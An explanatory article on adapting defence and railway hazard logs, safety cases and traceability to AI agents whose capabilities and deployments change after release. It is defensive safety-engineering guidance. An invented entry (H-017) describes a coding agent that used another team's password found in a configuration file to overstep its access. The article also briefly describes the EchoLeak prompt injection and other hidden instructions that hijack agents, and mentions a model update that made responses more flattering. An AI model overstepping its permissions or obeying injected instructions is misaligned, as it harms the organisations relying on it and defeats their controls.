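# Hazard logs for AI systems whose capabilities change after release

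## What a hazard log is, and how an AI system changes after release

The people responsible for a system's safety use a hazard log to list every way they know it could cause harm, what they have done about each one, and whether anything remains to be done. British defence engineers have kept hazard logs since the early 1990s, and railway engineers keep them for trains, signalling and stations. The practice developed for systems that are designed to do particular things and stay the same until somebody alters them. General-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants, fit that description badly. Developers learn what a model can do largely by trying it, and they keep learning after release.

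### One hazard on the railway

A hazard is a state of a system that could lead to an accident, and an accident is an unintended event, or series of events, that does harm. These definitions follow Abbott Risk Consulting's *international Engineering Safety Management Good Practice Handbook Volume 2* (2022), a railway project guide known as iESM. For example, a train driver might miss a signal that is red because another train is about to cross the junction ahead. Having a train beyond a red signal without permission is a hazard, even if nobody has been hurt yet, and the accident it could lead to is a collision.

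The accident sequence is the chain of events from the hazard's causes to the harm. More than one cause can start it. The driver may misread the signal, or both filaments of the red lamp may fail, leaving no red light to see. Before anyone is hurt, the second train also has to be in the way and the controls have to fail.

A control is any measure that removes a hazard, makes it less likely or limits its harm. The junction has several. The interlocking, the equipment that stops signals from giving conflicting permissions, detects the dead lamp and almost immediately turns other signals red. The overlap is a clear stretch of track beyond the signal, usually 183 metres long. According to *Signals passed at danger*, a page from Britain's rail regulator, ORR, a train generally has to run past the overlap before it can collide or derail. The Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) brakes a train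 that approaches a red signal too fast, which makes the hazard less likely, and also brakes a train that has passed one, which limits the harm. In 1999, before Britain fitted TPWS across the network, 31 people died when a suburban train passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove in London and collided head-on with a high-speed train.

Controls are imperfect and take resources, so engineers need a test for when they have done enough. The British test is ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". Under the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), an organisation applies it by weighing a risk (the likelihood of harm combined with its severity) against the trouble, time and money needed to control it. The organisation must reduce an intolerable risk whatever the effort and expense. It may stop reducing a tolerable risk once the effort and expense of any further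 reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

ORR judged that installing the more capable European Train Control System purely to protect against trains overrunning red signals was not reasonably practicable, because TPWS had already reduced the risk so much. It still saw an opportunity to fit the newer system wherever old signalling needed replacing anyway. An ALARP judgement of this sort depends on what is already in place and what the next measure would cost at the time.

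ORR's *Safety strategy chapter 11 signalling* (2025) attributes the remaining risk to signals without TPWS and to drivers who "reset and go", meaning they reset the equipment and continue without the signaller's authority. The latest TPWS equipment reduces the risk from resetting. A correctly installed control can still depend on how people behave around it, so an account of the hazard that mentions only the equipment will understate the risk.

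A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The safety case for the junction would contain the claim that the collision risk is tolerable and ALARP with these trains, at these speeds, under these operating rules, along with the argument and evidence for that claim.

### The log and the safety case

Def Stan 00-056, the Ministry of Defence standard that sets out these duties, defines the hazard log as the "continually updated record" of a system's hazards, accident sequences and accidents, including how the organisation is managing the risk of each. A contractor working to the standard must set up a log and keep the state of control of every hazard visible throughout the contract. Each hazard has its own entry and reference number. The entry for the junction would include the two causes, the collision they could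 lead to, the safeguards (the interlocking, the overlap and TPWS), an estimate of the remaining risk, the reasoning about ALARP, and a status such as open or closed.

The Ministry of Defence's *SMP11. Hazard Log* (2022), a procedure for its project teams, acknowledges that some people find the term "hazard log" misleading, because the log also covers accidents, controls and the justification for accepting risk. The procedure also states that the log is for events that could conceivably happen, not only those that already have. An incident register, by contrast, records events only after something has gone wrong.

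Under the procedure, the log is the primary source of the safety case's arguments, and teams should review it regularly so that those arguments do not fail unnoticed. Under the 2023 standard, contractors draw the safety case's evidence from a somewhat broader source, an "information set" that contains everything about the design and its analysis that matters to safety. They record the evidence that each safety requirement has been met in a form that the log can include or refer to.

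Either way, the safety case depends on the hazard log, not the reverse. Someone writing the safety case for the junction will claim that TPWS controls the overrun hazard, relying on the evidence the log entry refers to. If the entry is out of date, the argument is wrong. The Ministry of Defence warns that lost or imprecise traceability can seriously undermine the log and hence the safety case. The safety case adds reasoning that no single entry can contain, such as why the methods used to look for hazards were adequate.

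The defence definition of a hazard includes damage to property and the environment, but the defence definition of an accident requires that a person be killed or injured. iESM also covers only harm to people. Much of the harm an AI system could do in an office, such as destroying or leaking records, would injure nobody. A log for such systems therefore needs a broader definition of "accident" that includes serious loss.

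### Where the practice comes from

The Ministry of Defence issued the first, interim version of the standard on 5 April 1991. Geary (1991) gave the reasons for it in *Safety Management*, an article in the *Journal of Naval Engineering*. Engineers could see how a simple mechanical system might fail by looking at it, and their design rules had built up from experience, including accidents. They could not foresee software failures just by looking, and software developed too fast for the rules to keep up, because each advance went into service before anyone had consolidated the experience of the last. Geary wanted hazard analysis to begin early and produce evidence, and described the hazard log as central to what a safety assessor would need to see.

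In *Defence Standard 00-56* (December 1994), Hales presented an early hazard log database that ran under DOS or Windows 3.0 and had linked tables for hazards, accident sequences and components. Its sample entry, made up of test data, concerned a cam that might malfunction and cause a weapon to fire indiscriminately. According to the notes, the cam fell short of its safety target, but a replacement in better metal would cost too much and take too long. This is a brief, weak argument that the risk was as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), but anyone who opened the log could find it and object.

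The interim standard's title limited it to computers and programmable electronics in defence equipment. On 13 December 1996, the Ministry of Defence replaced it with a second issue, *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems*, whose title covers defence systems generally. Issue 3 made a larger change in January 2005. According to Hamilton's *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards*, the ministry stopped mandating specific processes and instead asked suppliers to justify their systems through safety cases with explicit arguments and compelling evidence.

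In Issue 8, dated 14 October 2023, the Ministry of Defence mainly changed every "should" to "shall" to avoid commercial ambiguity. This appears to be the latest issue, as a standards retailer listed it as current in January 2026 and the ministry's companion guidance, Part 2 Issue 6, as current in April. The standard binds a supplier only through a contract with the ministry, and the parties can agree to tailor it.

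Railway guidance has a separate history. For years the British rail industry's handbook was the Yellow Book. Its third issue was *Engineering Safety Management (The Yellow Book) Fundamentals and Guidance* (2000), from RSSB, the industry's safety and standards body. The fourth, RSSB's *Engineering Safety Management (The yellow Book) Fundamentals and Guidance* (2007), replaced it on 1 July 2007. RSSB withdrew the fourth issue on 1 January 2012 and did not publish a fifth.

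An international working group published iESM in April 2013. *Engineering safety management*, a notice from Australia's rail safety regulator (ONRSR), says iESM contains much of the Yellow Book's guidance and encourages industry to consider using it. The volume on projects reached Issue 1.4 in May 2022, and the handbook is still in use. Acmena's training course, *International Engineering Safety Management (iESM)*, listed dates up to November 2026. iESM describes good practice, but none of it is compulsory, and readers may achieve the same result by other means.

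### What can change once an AI model is in use

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers called weights, often many billions of them, and not from rules that a programmer wrote. The developer sets the weights by training, which means running the program on very large amounts of text, code and other material and adjusting the weights a little each time to improve its output. After training, the weights stay fixed until the developer changes them. No one ever writes a complete list of the functions the model should have, the way a signalling engineer would for an interlocking.

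Developers therefore have to find out what their model can do. Elicitation means drawing out a model's capabilities through prompting, tools, extra computation or fine-tuning (a short further round of training). The results depend on how much effort testers put in. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of completing a task on each independent attempt. A tester who allows one attempt will record a failure 95% of the time. A tester who allows fifty attempts with the same model weights, and can recognise a correct result, will see at least one success about 92% of the time, because 1 − 0.95^50 is roughly 0.92.

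A model on its own only produces output, usually text. A scaffold is the software around it that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. For example, a scaffold can run a command the model has written, feed back the result and ask for the next step. A model working in this way is called an agent. A safeguard is a measure that the developer, or the company using the model, takes against harmful behaviour or misuse. Examples are training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and requiring a person to approve certain actions. In a hazard log, safeguards are called controls.

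Geary concludes that "it is the system that may be dangerous, not the software on its own", and this applies to AI with little adjustment. Abbott Risk Consulting draws a related distinction between a product and a system. A supplier can anticipate a product's likely hazards by making assumptions about where it will be used, but engineers can establish them definitively only for a specific application. A general-purpose model is an extreme case of a product in this sense, because its developer can foresee only some of its applications.

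Three different things can then happen after release, and they damage a log entry in different ways.

People may discover that a model can do more than anyone had seen it do, even though the system in service has not changed. Someone finds a better way to prompt the model, or lets it work for longer, and it succeeds at a task it failed in the original tests. If someone closed a hazard log entry because of that failure, the entry was already wrong at the time. The closest equivalent in conventional engineering is a latent fault, such as a software bug that goes unnoticed until the right circumstances trigger it. Engineers can search for bugs by checking the code against its specification, but they cannot find an unsuspected ability this way because it does not depart from any specification.

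The model can also stay the same while its surroundings change. A company that has used a model to draft database commands for its staff to run might give the model a scaffold and a password so that it can run them itself. The log entry may have been sound when written, but it covers a use that has since ended. Defence engineers know this problem, and the Ministry of Defence cautions that a normal function which contributes to no hazard in one setting can lead to hazardous behaviour in another. With AI, such a change takes less work, because someone who has never heard of the hazard log may be able to connect a model to a new tool in an afternoon.

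The remaining possibility is a model update, which is a change to the weights, the safeguards or the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives before each user's request). The entry then describes a version that is no longer in service. The older practice is best prepared for this case, because the defence standard requires contractors to record the exact configuration of each system they deliver and to revise the hazard analysis after every change, planned or not. An update can matter even if the weights stay the same. For example, relaxing a filter weakens a control without changing the model's abilities.

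These categories sometimes overlap. A better scaffold counts as elicitation when a tester tries a model in it, but as new tools when a company ships it to customers. Fine-tuning a laboratory copy to see what the released version could be made to do is not an update to the version customers use. The distinction is still useful because different people learn about each kind of change. The developer knows about the updates it makes. New tools and uses are often visible only to the company that adds them. Anyone may discover a previously unknown ability, including people with no duty to tell the developer or that company.

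When a signalling engineer marks the entry for the junction "closed", it means that the agreed actions are complete and that someone with the authority to do so has accepted the remaining risk. That acceptance depends on a signal, a braking system and a track layout that will be much the same next year. It is less clear what "closed" can mean for an AI system, because the model may be able to do more than its testers saw, may acquire tools they never considered, or may be replaced by a different version while the entry stays the same.

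## How a hazard gets into the log

Careless wording in a new entry is hard to repair later. Under the Ministry of Defence's SMP11 procedure, a project team prepares the log before entering any hazards. The team chooses a paper or electronic format, appoints an administrator, and agrees on the risk categories and the meaning of each status.

### The five parts of the log

The Ministry of Defence suggests dividing the log into five parts. The introduction identifies the system, describes what people will use it for, and sets out the scales for severity and probability. Later readers need those scales to tell how bad a "major" accident is and how often a "remote" one might happen.

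Accident data come next, followed by hazard data. Each accident has a reference number, a short description, a severity category and a list of the hazards that could cause it. Each hazard has its own number and a description of the functions or components involved and their state. The hazard data also cover whether the risk needs to be reduced further, how the team could reduce it, and what the team did or why it did nothing.

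The team describes each hazard and each accident once, in separate entries linked by reference number. This avoids repetition, because one hazard can lead to several accidents and several hazards can lead to the same accident. For example, a train that has passed a red signal might collide or derail, and failed brakes might also cause a collision.

The fourth part is a brief statement of the system's current overall risk class that makes sense on its own. The last part is a journal, which gives the date the log began, the entries the team has made, and the reports and committee minutes they are based on. An auditor can use it to work out what the team decided, when and why.

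The introduction is probably the hardest part to write for a general-purpose AI model, because the developer cannot list all the model's uses. A company that gives the model one job, such as maintaining its order-processing software, can describe that use in a paragraph.

### The fields of an entry

In iESM, Abbott Risk Consulting concentrates on the single entry. Each one should have:

- a unique reference and a brief description of the hazard;
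- its causes, and a reference to the full analysis;
- the assumptions and limitations of that analysis, including any restrictions on how people may use the system;
- the method of judging the risk, and the estimate if there is one;
- the status;
- the outstanding actions and who is responsible for them;
- the agreed controls, and whether the team has implemented and validated each one.

Project teams may also want to record the controls they considered and rejected. In some countries they may need such records to show that they complied with the law.

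The ministry's suggested hazard data have no separate fields for causes or assumptions. An AI team would want both, since a newly discovered ability will usually matter because it is a new cause of a hazard or because it makes an assumption false.

Abbott Risk Consulting accepts three ways of judging the risk. A team can show that it has followed accepted standards, compare the system with a similar one known to be safe, or estimate likelihood and severity directly. Standards are enough only if they cover all the risk from the hazard, and a comparison works only if no difference between the two systems could significantly increase the risk. Few AI agents are likely to meet either condition, so their teams will mostly have to estimate the risk directly, often from expert judgement.

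The *Checklist for evaluation of a Project Hazard Record* (2021) from CRR, Ireland's rail regulator, adds the hazard's origin, the risk before and after additional controls, and a single risk owner. The Ministry of Defence instead gives each control its own owner, because a hazard usually has several kinds of control, and leaves the hazard as a whole to the person with overall authority. This suits AI agents better because the people who can retrain a model, restrict its access and restore a backup rarely work in the same team, or even the same company.

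### Who may change the log, and when

The Ministry of Defence generally expects an update in any of these situations:

- someone identifies a relevant hazard or potential accident, through formal analysis or because the design, a procedure or the operating environment has changed;
- a relevant incident occurs, perhaps during testing;
- new information about an existing hazard, incident or accident comes to light, or someone issues or reissues a safety document.

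Abbott Risk Consulting's list also includes more routine events, such as assigning an action or validating a control.

Suppose a tester discovers that an unchanged AI model can do something nobody had seen it do. The design is the same, nothing has gone wrong, and the log may contain no related hazard. None of these triggers clearly applies unless somebody analyses the finding.

For complex projects with many suppliers or departments, CRR suggests an optional holding list for proposed hazards that nobody has analysed yet. Each item has an identifier, a date, a description, an origin and an outcome, such as "hazard raised" or "duplicate". Such a list would help an AI team, which could record every capability finding on it and require a decision on each.

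Under SMP11, only the administrator may add, edit or close hazards, and everyone else can only read the log. Abbott Risk Consulting lets the project decide who may make changes, but wants each change recorded. A single administrator keeps the log consistent but could become a bottleneck if findings arrive every day. Letting any member of staff add to the holding list would ease the bottleneck without loosening control of the log.

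Even the administrator should not delete a hazard. If the team decides that a hazard is irrelevant, the Ministry of Defence has the team close the entry and mark it "out of scope" or "not considered credible", with the reasons. The log could feature in legal proceedings, so the ministry wants its contents to be accurate and attributable. AI teams have another reason to keep dismissed hazards. A team may have marked a hazard "not considered credible" only because the model seemed unable to do something, and people need to be able to find that judgement if the model later does it.

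The ministry also warns that a clear audit trail can make badly defined hazards very difficult to reorganise. Suppose a team creates a dozen entries with titles such as "can find passwords" and "can write database commands", then realises that all twelve are causes of the same hazard. To combine them, the team has to write a new entry, move the controls across, close the old entries with reasons, and correct every document that refers to them. The ministry advises teams to design and agree the structure before entering any data.

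### Turning a capability into a hazard

A model's capability is a causal factor, which is Abbott Risk Consulting's term for any condition or event that might contribute to a hazard. For example, a team might find that its model can write exploits, which are code that takes advantage of a software flaw, such as to get into a system without permission. The team may be tempted to open an entry straight away, but the finding does not describe the state of any system, or who might come to harm and how.

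The Ministry of Defence's standard defines a hazard more loosely, as an "item, event, activity, or situation" with the potential to cause harm. One could argue that this includes a capability, but a hazard description in SMP11 needs functions or components and their states, and a capability alone doesn't specify a state.

To find the hazard, the team has to decide which system it means. Abbott Risk Consulting recommends defining a hazard at the system's boundary, as the last event inside the system on the way to the accident. If the system is a public chatbot that runs on the model, the hazard is that the chatbot gives a working exploit to someone who intends to use it. The accident is a break-in at another organisation, which can happen only if the attacker finds a target that still has the flaw.

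If the same model runs a coding agent on a company's network, the last event inside the system is the agent sending an unauthorised command. The agent might have used an exploit to get past a permission check, and the accident might be the loss of the company's records. This hazard and the chatbot's share a cause but need different controls. Training the model to refuse suspicious requests may help with the chatbot, while restricted accounts and backups matter more for the agent.

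The team works backwards from the hazard to look for other causes. The agent could also send an unauthorised command without exploiting anything, because it found a password or misunderstood an instruction. If the log contained only "can write exploits", the team might train the model not to write them and leave the passwords where the agent could find them.

The team then works forwards, asking what else would have to happen before anyone suffered a loss and which controls might prevent it. If nobody can describe a credible path to harm, the team leaves the finding on the holding list and records the reason.

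### Harm without a failure, and behaviour nobody expected

Many methods for finding hazards start with something going wrong. In failure mode and effects analysis, for example, engineers identify technical failures and work out their effects. The Ministry of Defence's Def Stan 00-056 also requires contractors to consider the undesired effects of normal functions. This requirement appears twice, each time with a note that it is especially important for contractors who integrate systems.

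Hazard analysis for AI agents should cover more than component failures. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to remove duplicate customer records. The agent writes a valid command and the database carries it out correctly, but the records belonged to different customers with the same name. No component failed, so an analysis confined to failures could miss the hazard.

One method in iESM, functional hazard analysis, is easy to extend to AI agents. Engineers consider what would happen if each function did not operate, operated incorrectly or operated at the wrong time. A general-purpose model has no complete list of functions, but an agent's scaffold has a list of tools, such as reading a file or running a command. A team can ask the same questions about each tool, and also ask what harm it could do while working as intended.

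Def Stan 00-056 also covers unexpected behaviour, but in a guidance note rather than a binding "shall" clause. The Ministry of Defence accepts that autonomous systems may behave unexpectedly because of their design. Contractors should analyse such behaviour to judge whether it is part of the design or counter-evidence, meaning evidence that the system may not meet a safety requirement.

An AI agent has no full specification to check its behaviour against, and people often buy one because it can find solutions they had not thought of. Surprise is therefore a poor test, and the team needs to check the behaviour against its safety requirements. An agent that cannot install a piece of software might write a replacement, which may surprise everyone without breaching any requirement. If it instead installs the software using a colleague's password, it breaches a requirement to use only its own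 account. This breach is counter-evidence, even if the engineer got the desired result and nobody lost anything.

The test works only if someone has written the requirement. When behaviour is worrying but breaches no requirement, the team should consider whether one is missing.

### Where the hazards come from

AI hazards can enter a log through planned analysis, evaluations, red-teaming, incidents and reports from outsiders, and each of these sources is incomplete in a different way.

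Teams traditionally start with planned analysis. Abbott Risk Consulting recommends reviewing the hazards of earlier versions and similar systems, then searching for new ones with people who know the system, typically from the supplier, and people who know where it will operate, typically from the user. The team should keep very unlikely hazards and leave out impossible ones, such as a tsunami damaging signals in Berlin. It is harder to call a hazard impossible for an AI model, because some of the model's abilities may not have been discovered yet.

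Evaluations are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. They mostly produce capability findings, from which the team must identify hazards. In red-teaming, people try to make a system misbehave, so they often find a cause and a hazardous state but may not establish what harm would follow. An incident can reveal a whole accident sequence, but only the one that happened.

Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *FLARE-AI* that developers and deployers cannot identify every critical flaw themselves, particularly when people use a system in ways its developer never considered. Outsiders bring different expertise and have no stake in the product. The difficulty is getting their findings to someone who can act on them.

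### Reports from outsiders

FLARE-AI is an open-source system for reporting AI flaws. To design it, Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. The existing forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only 3 of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports. Developers wanted to know the model, its version and how the reporter had accessed it, for example through a website or another company's product. Of these details, most forms had a standard field only for the model's name, which isn't enough to show which log the report belongs in.

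Someone using FLARE-AI begins by answering three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, FLARE-AI refers the reporter to the appropriate authorities instead of accepting the report in the usual way. Otherwise, the answers determine whether the report is classed as a real-world incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard. Longpre and colleagues define a hazard as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, which is close to what the word means in a hazard log.

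Reporters told the designers they wanted a short form, while recipients wanted detail. As a compromise, the form has six required fields and up to 30 in all, and it shows questions only when they are relevant. The software then produces a machine-readable report and suggests recipients, including developers, incident databases and coordinators such as the CERT Coordination Center, which handles software vulnerabilities affecting several suppliers. Reporters choose where to send the report, or download it and send it themselves. FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally.

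Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre released a demo of their flaw-reporting system on 1 July 2026 (*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, 2026). At launch, it delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. Its designers have tried it with security researchers but have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster responses.

The recipient of a hazard report decides what happens to it. In March 2026, OpenAI launched a public scheme for reporting safety problems (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI launches safety bug bounty for AI abuse risks*). Under OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty*, the safety and security bounty teams assess submissions and may move them between the two programmes, depending on their scope and who owns the problem. The scheme covers potentially harmful actions by OpenAI's agents. It also covers cases where an attacker's text hijacks a user's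 agent, but only if the behaviour can be reproduced at least 50% of the time.

That threshold may be reasonable for a bounty scheme, but it is much too high for a hazard log. An attack that works 5% of the time would not qualify, yet an attacker who tried it on 1,000 agents could expect to hijack about 50. The team should put a report of such an attack on its holding list even if the bounty scheme rejects it. The team can then open an entry, add a cause to an existing one, or record why it did neither.

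Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, even where the same flaw could affect several models. Fear of legal action may also deter researchers. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes a safe harbour from HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programmes. Participating organisations agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised and not to take legal action over it, but only for AI systems they own or control. A researcher testing a coding agent inside a customer's network may therefore need the customer's permission as well as the developer's.

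### An invented entry

In this invented example, a company uses a coding agent to maintain its order-processing software. The agent is supposed to work on a test database and not touch production data, the live records the business depends on. During an evaluation, the agent could not finish a task with its own account. It found a password for another team's test database in an old configuration file and used it.

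Nobody lost any data, and the tester put the finding on the holding list. The database team then discovered that similar files contained production passwords. Because its log counts serious loss as an accident, the company now had a credible accident sequence and opened an entry.

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Reference | H-017 |
| System and use | Coding agent: model version 4.1 with scaffold release 2.3. Engineers use it to fix and extend the order-processing software. |
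| Date and origin | 11 May 2026. Holding-list item P-052, from an evaluation. |
| Hazard | The agent is sending commands that alter production data without authorisation. |
| Causes | (a) The agent finds and uses a production password. (b) An engineer's instruction does not specify which database to use. (c) An attacker hides instructions in a file that the agent reads. (d) The agent exploits a flaw in the database's access controls. |
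| Accident | Permanent loss or corruption of customer orders. |
| Accident sequence | A task fails on the test database. The agent finds a production password and runs a clean-up command on the live database. The database accepts it and deletes current orders. Nobody notices until the last good backup has expired. |
| Controls and owners | C1: the agent's own account can reach only the test database (platform team; in place and validated). C2: an engineer must approve any command that changes data (tools team; in place, but not validated for commands inside scripts). C3: nightly backups, kept for 14 days (database team; in place, but restoration not validated). C4: no production passwords in files the agent can read (database team; agreed, but not in place). |
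| Assumptions and limitations | Engineers read commands before approving them. In the evaluation, testers allowed ten attempts per task with the standard scaffold. They did not see cause (d). |
| Method of judging risk | Direct estimate, by expert judgement. |
| Risk before further action | Severity: major. Likelihood: occasional. The risk needs further reduction. |
| Risk after further action | To be estimated when the actions are complete. |
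| Actions | Database team: remove and replace the exposed passwords, and test restoration from a backup. Tools team: test whether C2 catches changes made by scripts. |
| Rejected control | Removing the agent's ability to run commands, because it could not then test its own changes. |
| Supporting documents | Evaluation record E-12; hazard workshop report W-03. |
| Status | Open |
| Journal | 11 May 2026: the administrator opened H-017 and marked P-052 "hazard raised". |

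## Tracing an entry to its controls, evidence and system version

Entry H-017 refers to four controls, an evaluation record and a version of the agent. These references are useful only if people can later follow them in either direction. An engineer should be able to go from the entry to the test that shows a control works and, if that test turns out to contain a mistake, find every entry that relies on it.

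### Links in both directions

A safety requirement is a condition that a system must meet to control a hazard. Under Def Stan 00-056, the Ministry of Defence requires contractors to keep records that trace each safety requirement to its source and each source to its requirements. The source is usually a hazard, but it may be a failure or a clause in a law or policy. Contractors must also record evidence that the requirements are complete, consistent and unambiguous, and that the system meets each one. If they cannot show that the system meets a requirement, they must highlight and justify this.

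In the invented example, control C1 becomes requirement R-31: the agent's own account must not be able to connect to the production database. The evidence is test T-07, in which the platform team tried to connect from that account and the database refused the connection. A reader can trace hazard H-017 through R-31 to T-07, or work back from T-07 to the hazard.

Someone working down from a hazard may find that it has no requirement, or that nobody has tested the requirement. Someone working up from a requirement may find no hazard above it, which, according to the ministry's guidance, may mean the contractor missed one. Suppose the tools team has limited the agent to 200 commands an hour and nobody remembers why. Perhaps an engineer worried that the agent would overload a shared server. Unless the team adds that hazard to the log, the next engineer may remove the limit as a nuisance.

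The Ministry of Defence considers these links fundamental because, without them, nobody can tell how the results of detailed work help to show that the system meets its requirements. On its own, T-07 only records a refused connection. If the team loses the link, H-017 will still list C1 as validated, but nobody will be able to check that or notice when it stops being true. A vague link, such as a citation to an entire 80-page security report, would do similar damage because every revision of the report would seem to affect H-017, and people would soon stop checking.

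An earlier version of NASA's *SWE-052*, a rule for the agency's software projects, breaks the chain into smaller steps. For software in classes A, B and C, project managers link requirements to hazards, tests, known failures to comply and design components, and they link those components to the code. An AI team can maintain most of these links, but not the ones that lead into the model.

### Where machine learning breaks the chain

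Nobody can identify the weights that make a model leave a password alone, whereas an engineer can identify the code that makes a railway interlocking turn a signal red.

The UK Ministry of Defence acknowledges this problem in two notes in the 2023 issue. When a system contains machine learning, contractors may be unable to trace requirements into the software. They must still preserve the intent of each requirement as they break it down, and document their approach in the safety management plan. They must also provide alternative arguments about how the system implements its requirements, so that the hazard log remains valid. For details, the ministry refers them to its companion standard on software and programmable hardware, *Requirements for Safety of Programmable Elements (PE) in Defence Systems* (2021).

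This exception covers only the link from a requirement into the software, so contractors still have to link hazards to requirements and requirements to evidence. The notes do not list acceptable arguments.

Regulators and standards bodies in other industries are working on the same gap. In 2020, the European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, and the company Daedalean proposed a W-shaped development process for neural networks. It adds machine-learning steps to the traditional V-shaped process, in which engineers break requirements down into a design and then test their way back up. Evidence from this process can show that developers managed their data and training carefully, but not that the finished model meets a particular requirement. For rail, CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2026), a draft amendment to the European software standard, adds guidance on machine learning without changing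 the core requirements. The formal enquiry began in April 2026, and publication is due in April 2027.

### What can stand in for the missing link

Behavioural tests directly check whether the agent's behaviour meets a requirement. The Ministry of Defence normally prefers tests to other evidence. For H-017, testers could leave a production password where the agent can access it during 300 tasks and count how often the agent uses it.

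Suppose the agent never used the password in 300 test tasks. An agent that used it on 1% of tasks would have only about a 5% chance of that result (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05), so a rate that high is unlikely. A rate of 0.1% is still quite possible, because such an agent would have about a 74% chance of the same result. At 1,000 tasks a day, it would use a password about once a day. The calculation also assumes that the test tasks resemble the real ones. The tests don't show why the agent behaved as it did, so nobody can be sure which new circumstances would change its behaviour.

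External safeguards are controls outside the model, such as the approval step in C2. This step is ordinary code, so the tools team can trace it in the usual way. But the team cannot trace anything that never reaches the safeguard, which may include commands inside scripts, or tell whether the engineer reads a command before approving it. If the safeguard is itself a model, such as one that screens commands for danger, it has the same missing link as the agent.

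*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) discusses EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which hidden instructions in an email could make the office assistant reveal private data. The assistant's scaffold detected neither the malicious input nor the harmful output. Outsiders cannot fully determine why because the scaffold's design is not public, so a customer relying on those safeguards would have had little to trace.

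Limits on access provide the most complete trace. R-31 leads to a permission setting, and the setting leads to T-07, without involving the model's weights. The limits do not cover other routes to the database, such as the passwords in the configuration files, or harm the agent could do with access it is supposed to have. If the company later allowed the agent to correct live orders, a permission test could not show that it would correct the right ones.

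The Ministry of Defence requires diverse evidence so that an error in one item does not compromise the whole safety argument. For H-017, the argument could rely mainly on the access limit, with behavioural tests covering ways to bypass it. The evidence is less diverse than it looks if the agent and the model that screens its commands share the same weights, because the same flaw could cause both to fail.

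### Recording exactly what is running

Evidence describes the system that was tested, which may not be the one in service. The Ministry of Defence requires a record of each delivered system's exact configuration, called the build state, which people can use to compare the two. Contractors give the record to everyone who needs it to preserve safety. After a modification, they update it and keep an audit trail. Two vehicles of the same type can have different build states because a workshop fitted a substitute part to one of them.

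Abbott Risk Consulting describes the aim as keeping the "information world" of records consistent with the "real world" of the delivered system. Otherwise, engineers cannot be sure that their evidence applies to that system.

H-017 identifies the system only as model version 4.1 with scaffold release 2.3, which leaves out much of what could change. A build state for an AI service needs at least the following:

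| Part | What to record | A change that could matter |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The exact version, not just the product name | The developer releases new weights under the same name |
| System prompt | The full text and its date | Someone deletes an instruction to use only test data |
| Scaffold and settings | The release, and settings such as temperature, which controls how much the output varies | A new release runs failed commands again automatically |
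| Tools and permissions | Each tool's version, the accounts available and what they can reach | An engineer connects a tool that installs software on live servers |
| Safeguard models | Their versions, and the score at which each blocks an action | The developer raises the score to reduce false alarms |
| Computation per task | The limits on attempts, time and text processed | The limit rises from ten attempts to a hundred |

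Two incidents that Ezell and colleagues describe show why a log entry needs to record more than the product name. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which kept its name but became noticeably more flattering. The following month, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

The limit on computation is easy to overlook because raising it does not change the model or its tools. But extra attempts can turn a likely failure into a likely success, so a test that allowed ten attempts would be poor evidence about a service that allows a hundred.

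For a hosted AI service, one organisation may not be able to fill in the whole table alone. The developer knows the weights and its own safeguards, while the customer knows which tools and accounts it has connected. The customer should record what the developer discloses, including any application conditions (restrictions on use that the developer's safety claims depend on), and mark the rest as unknown, because a blank could suggest that there was nothing to record.

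In the invented example, the administrator records these details as build state B-09 and adds that reference to entry H-017. The administrator also links the entry to R-31 and T-07 and notes that the developer has not disclosed the version of its safeguard model.

### Records for reconstructing an incident

A build state describes the agent but does not record what it did at a given time. For that, Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and deployers keep activity logs of the inputs and outputs of the model and the other components. They also recommend keeping system documentation, a change log for each new version, and details of how the agent used its tools.

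If customer orders disappeared, these records could help investigators distinguish the four causes in H-017. A record of how the agent gained access would show whether it used a production password. The engineer's prompt would show whether the engineer specified a database, and the files the agent read would reveal any hidden instructions. The database's responses and error messages might show that the agent had exploited a flaw in the access controls. Investigators may also have the model's reasoning trace, the text it produces while working through a task, but Ezell and colleagues warn that this text does not always reflect the reasoning behind the action.

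Each log record should include the time and an identifier for the model or component. Investigators can then trace a destructive command to the build state that produced it, and then to the evidence the team had relied on. To reproduce the incident, they may also need the temperature setting, the random seed (a number that fixes the program's random choices) and the state of the tools at the time.

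The developer's records may not last long enough. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. In H-017's accident sequence, nobody notices the loss until the last good backup has expired, 14 days later. If another three weeks passed, the developer's records could be gone too, so the company needs its own copy. The Ministry of Defence also considers automated logging vital for systems that produce a lot of data or operate remotely, where it may not be obvious that an incident has occurred.

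### Finding the entries that a change affects

Changes to a system's design, operation or environment can invalidate evidence, as *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (2014) points out. The indirect effects of a change are hard to trace. In *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, Kelly and McDermid drew on discussions with safety engineers at Rolls-Royce, who struggled to find these effects in long written safety cases. They proposed drawing the argument as a network of claims, evidence and context, then following the links from whatever had changed.

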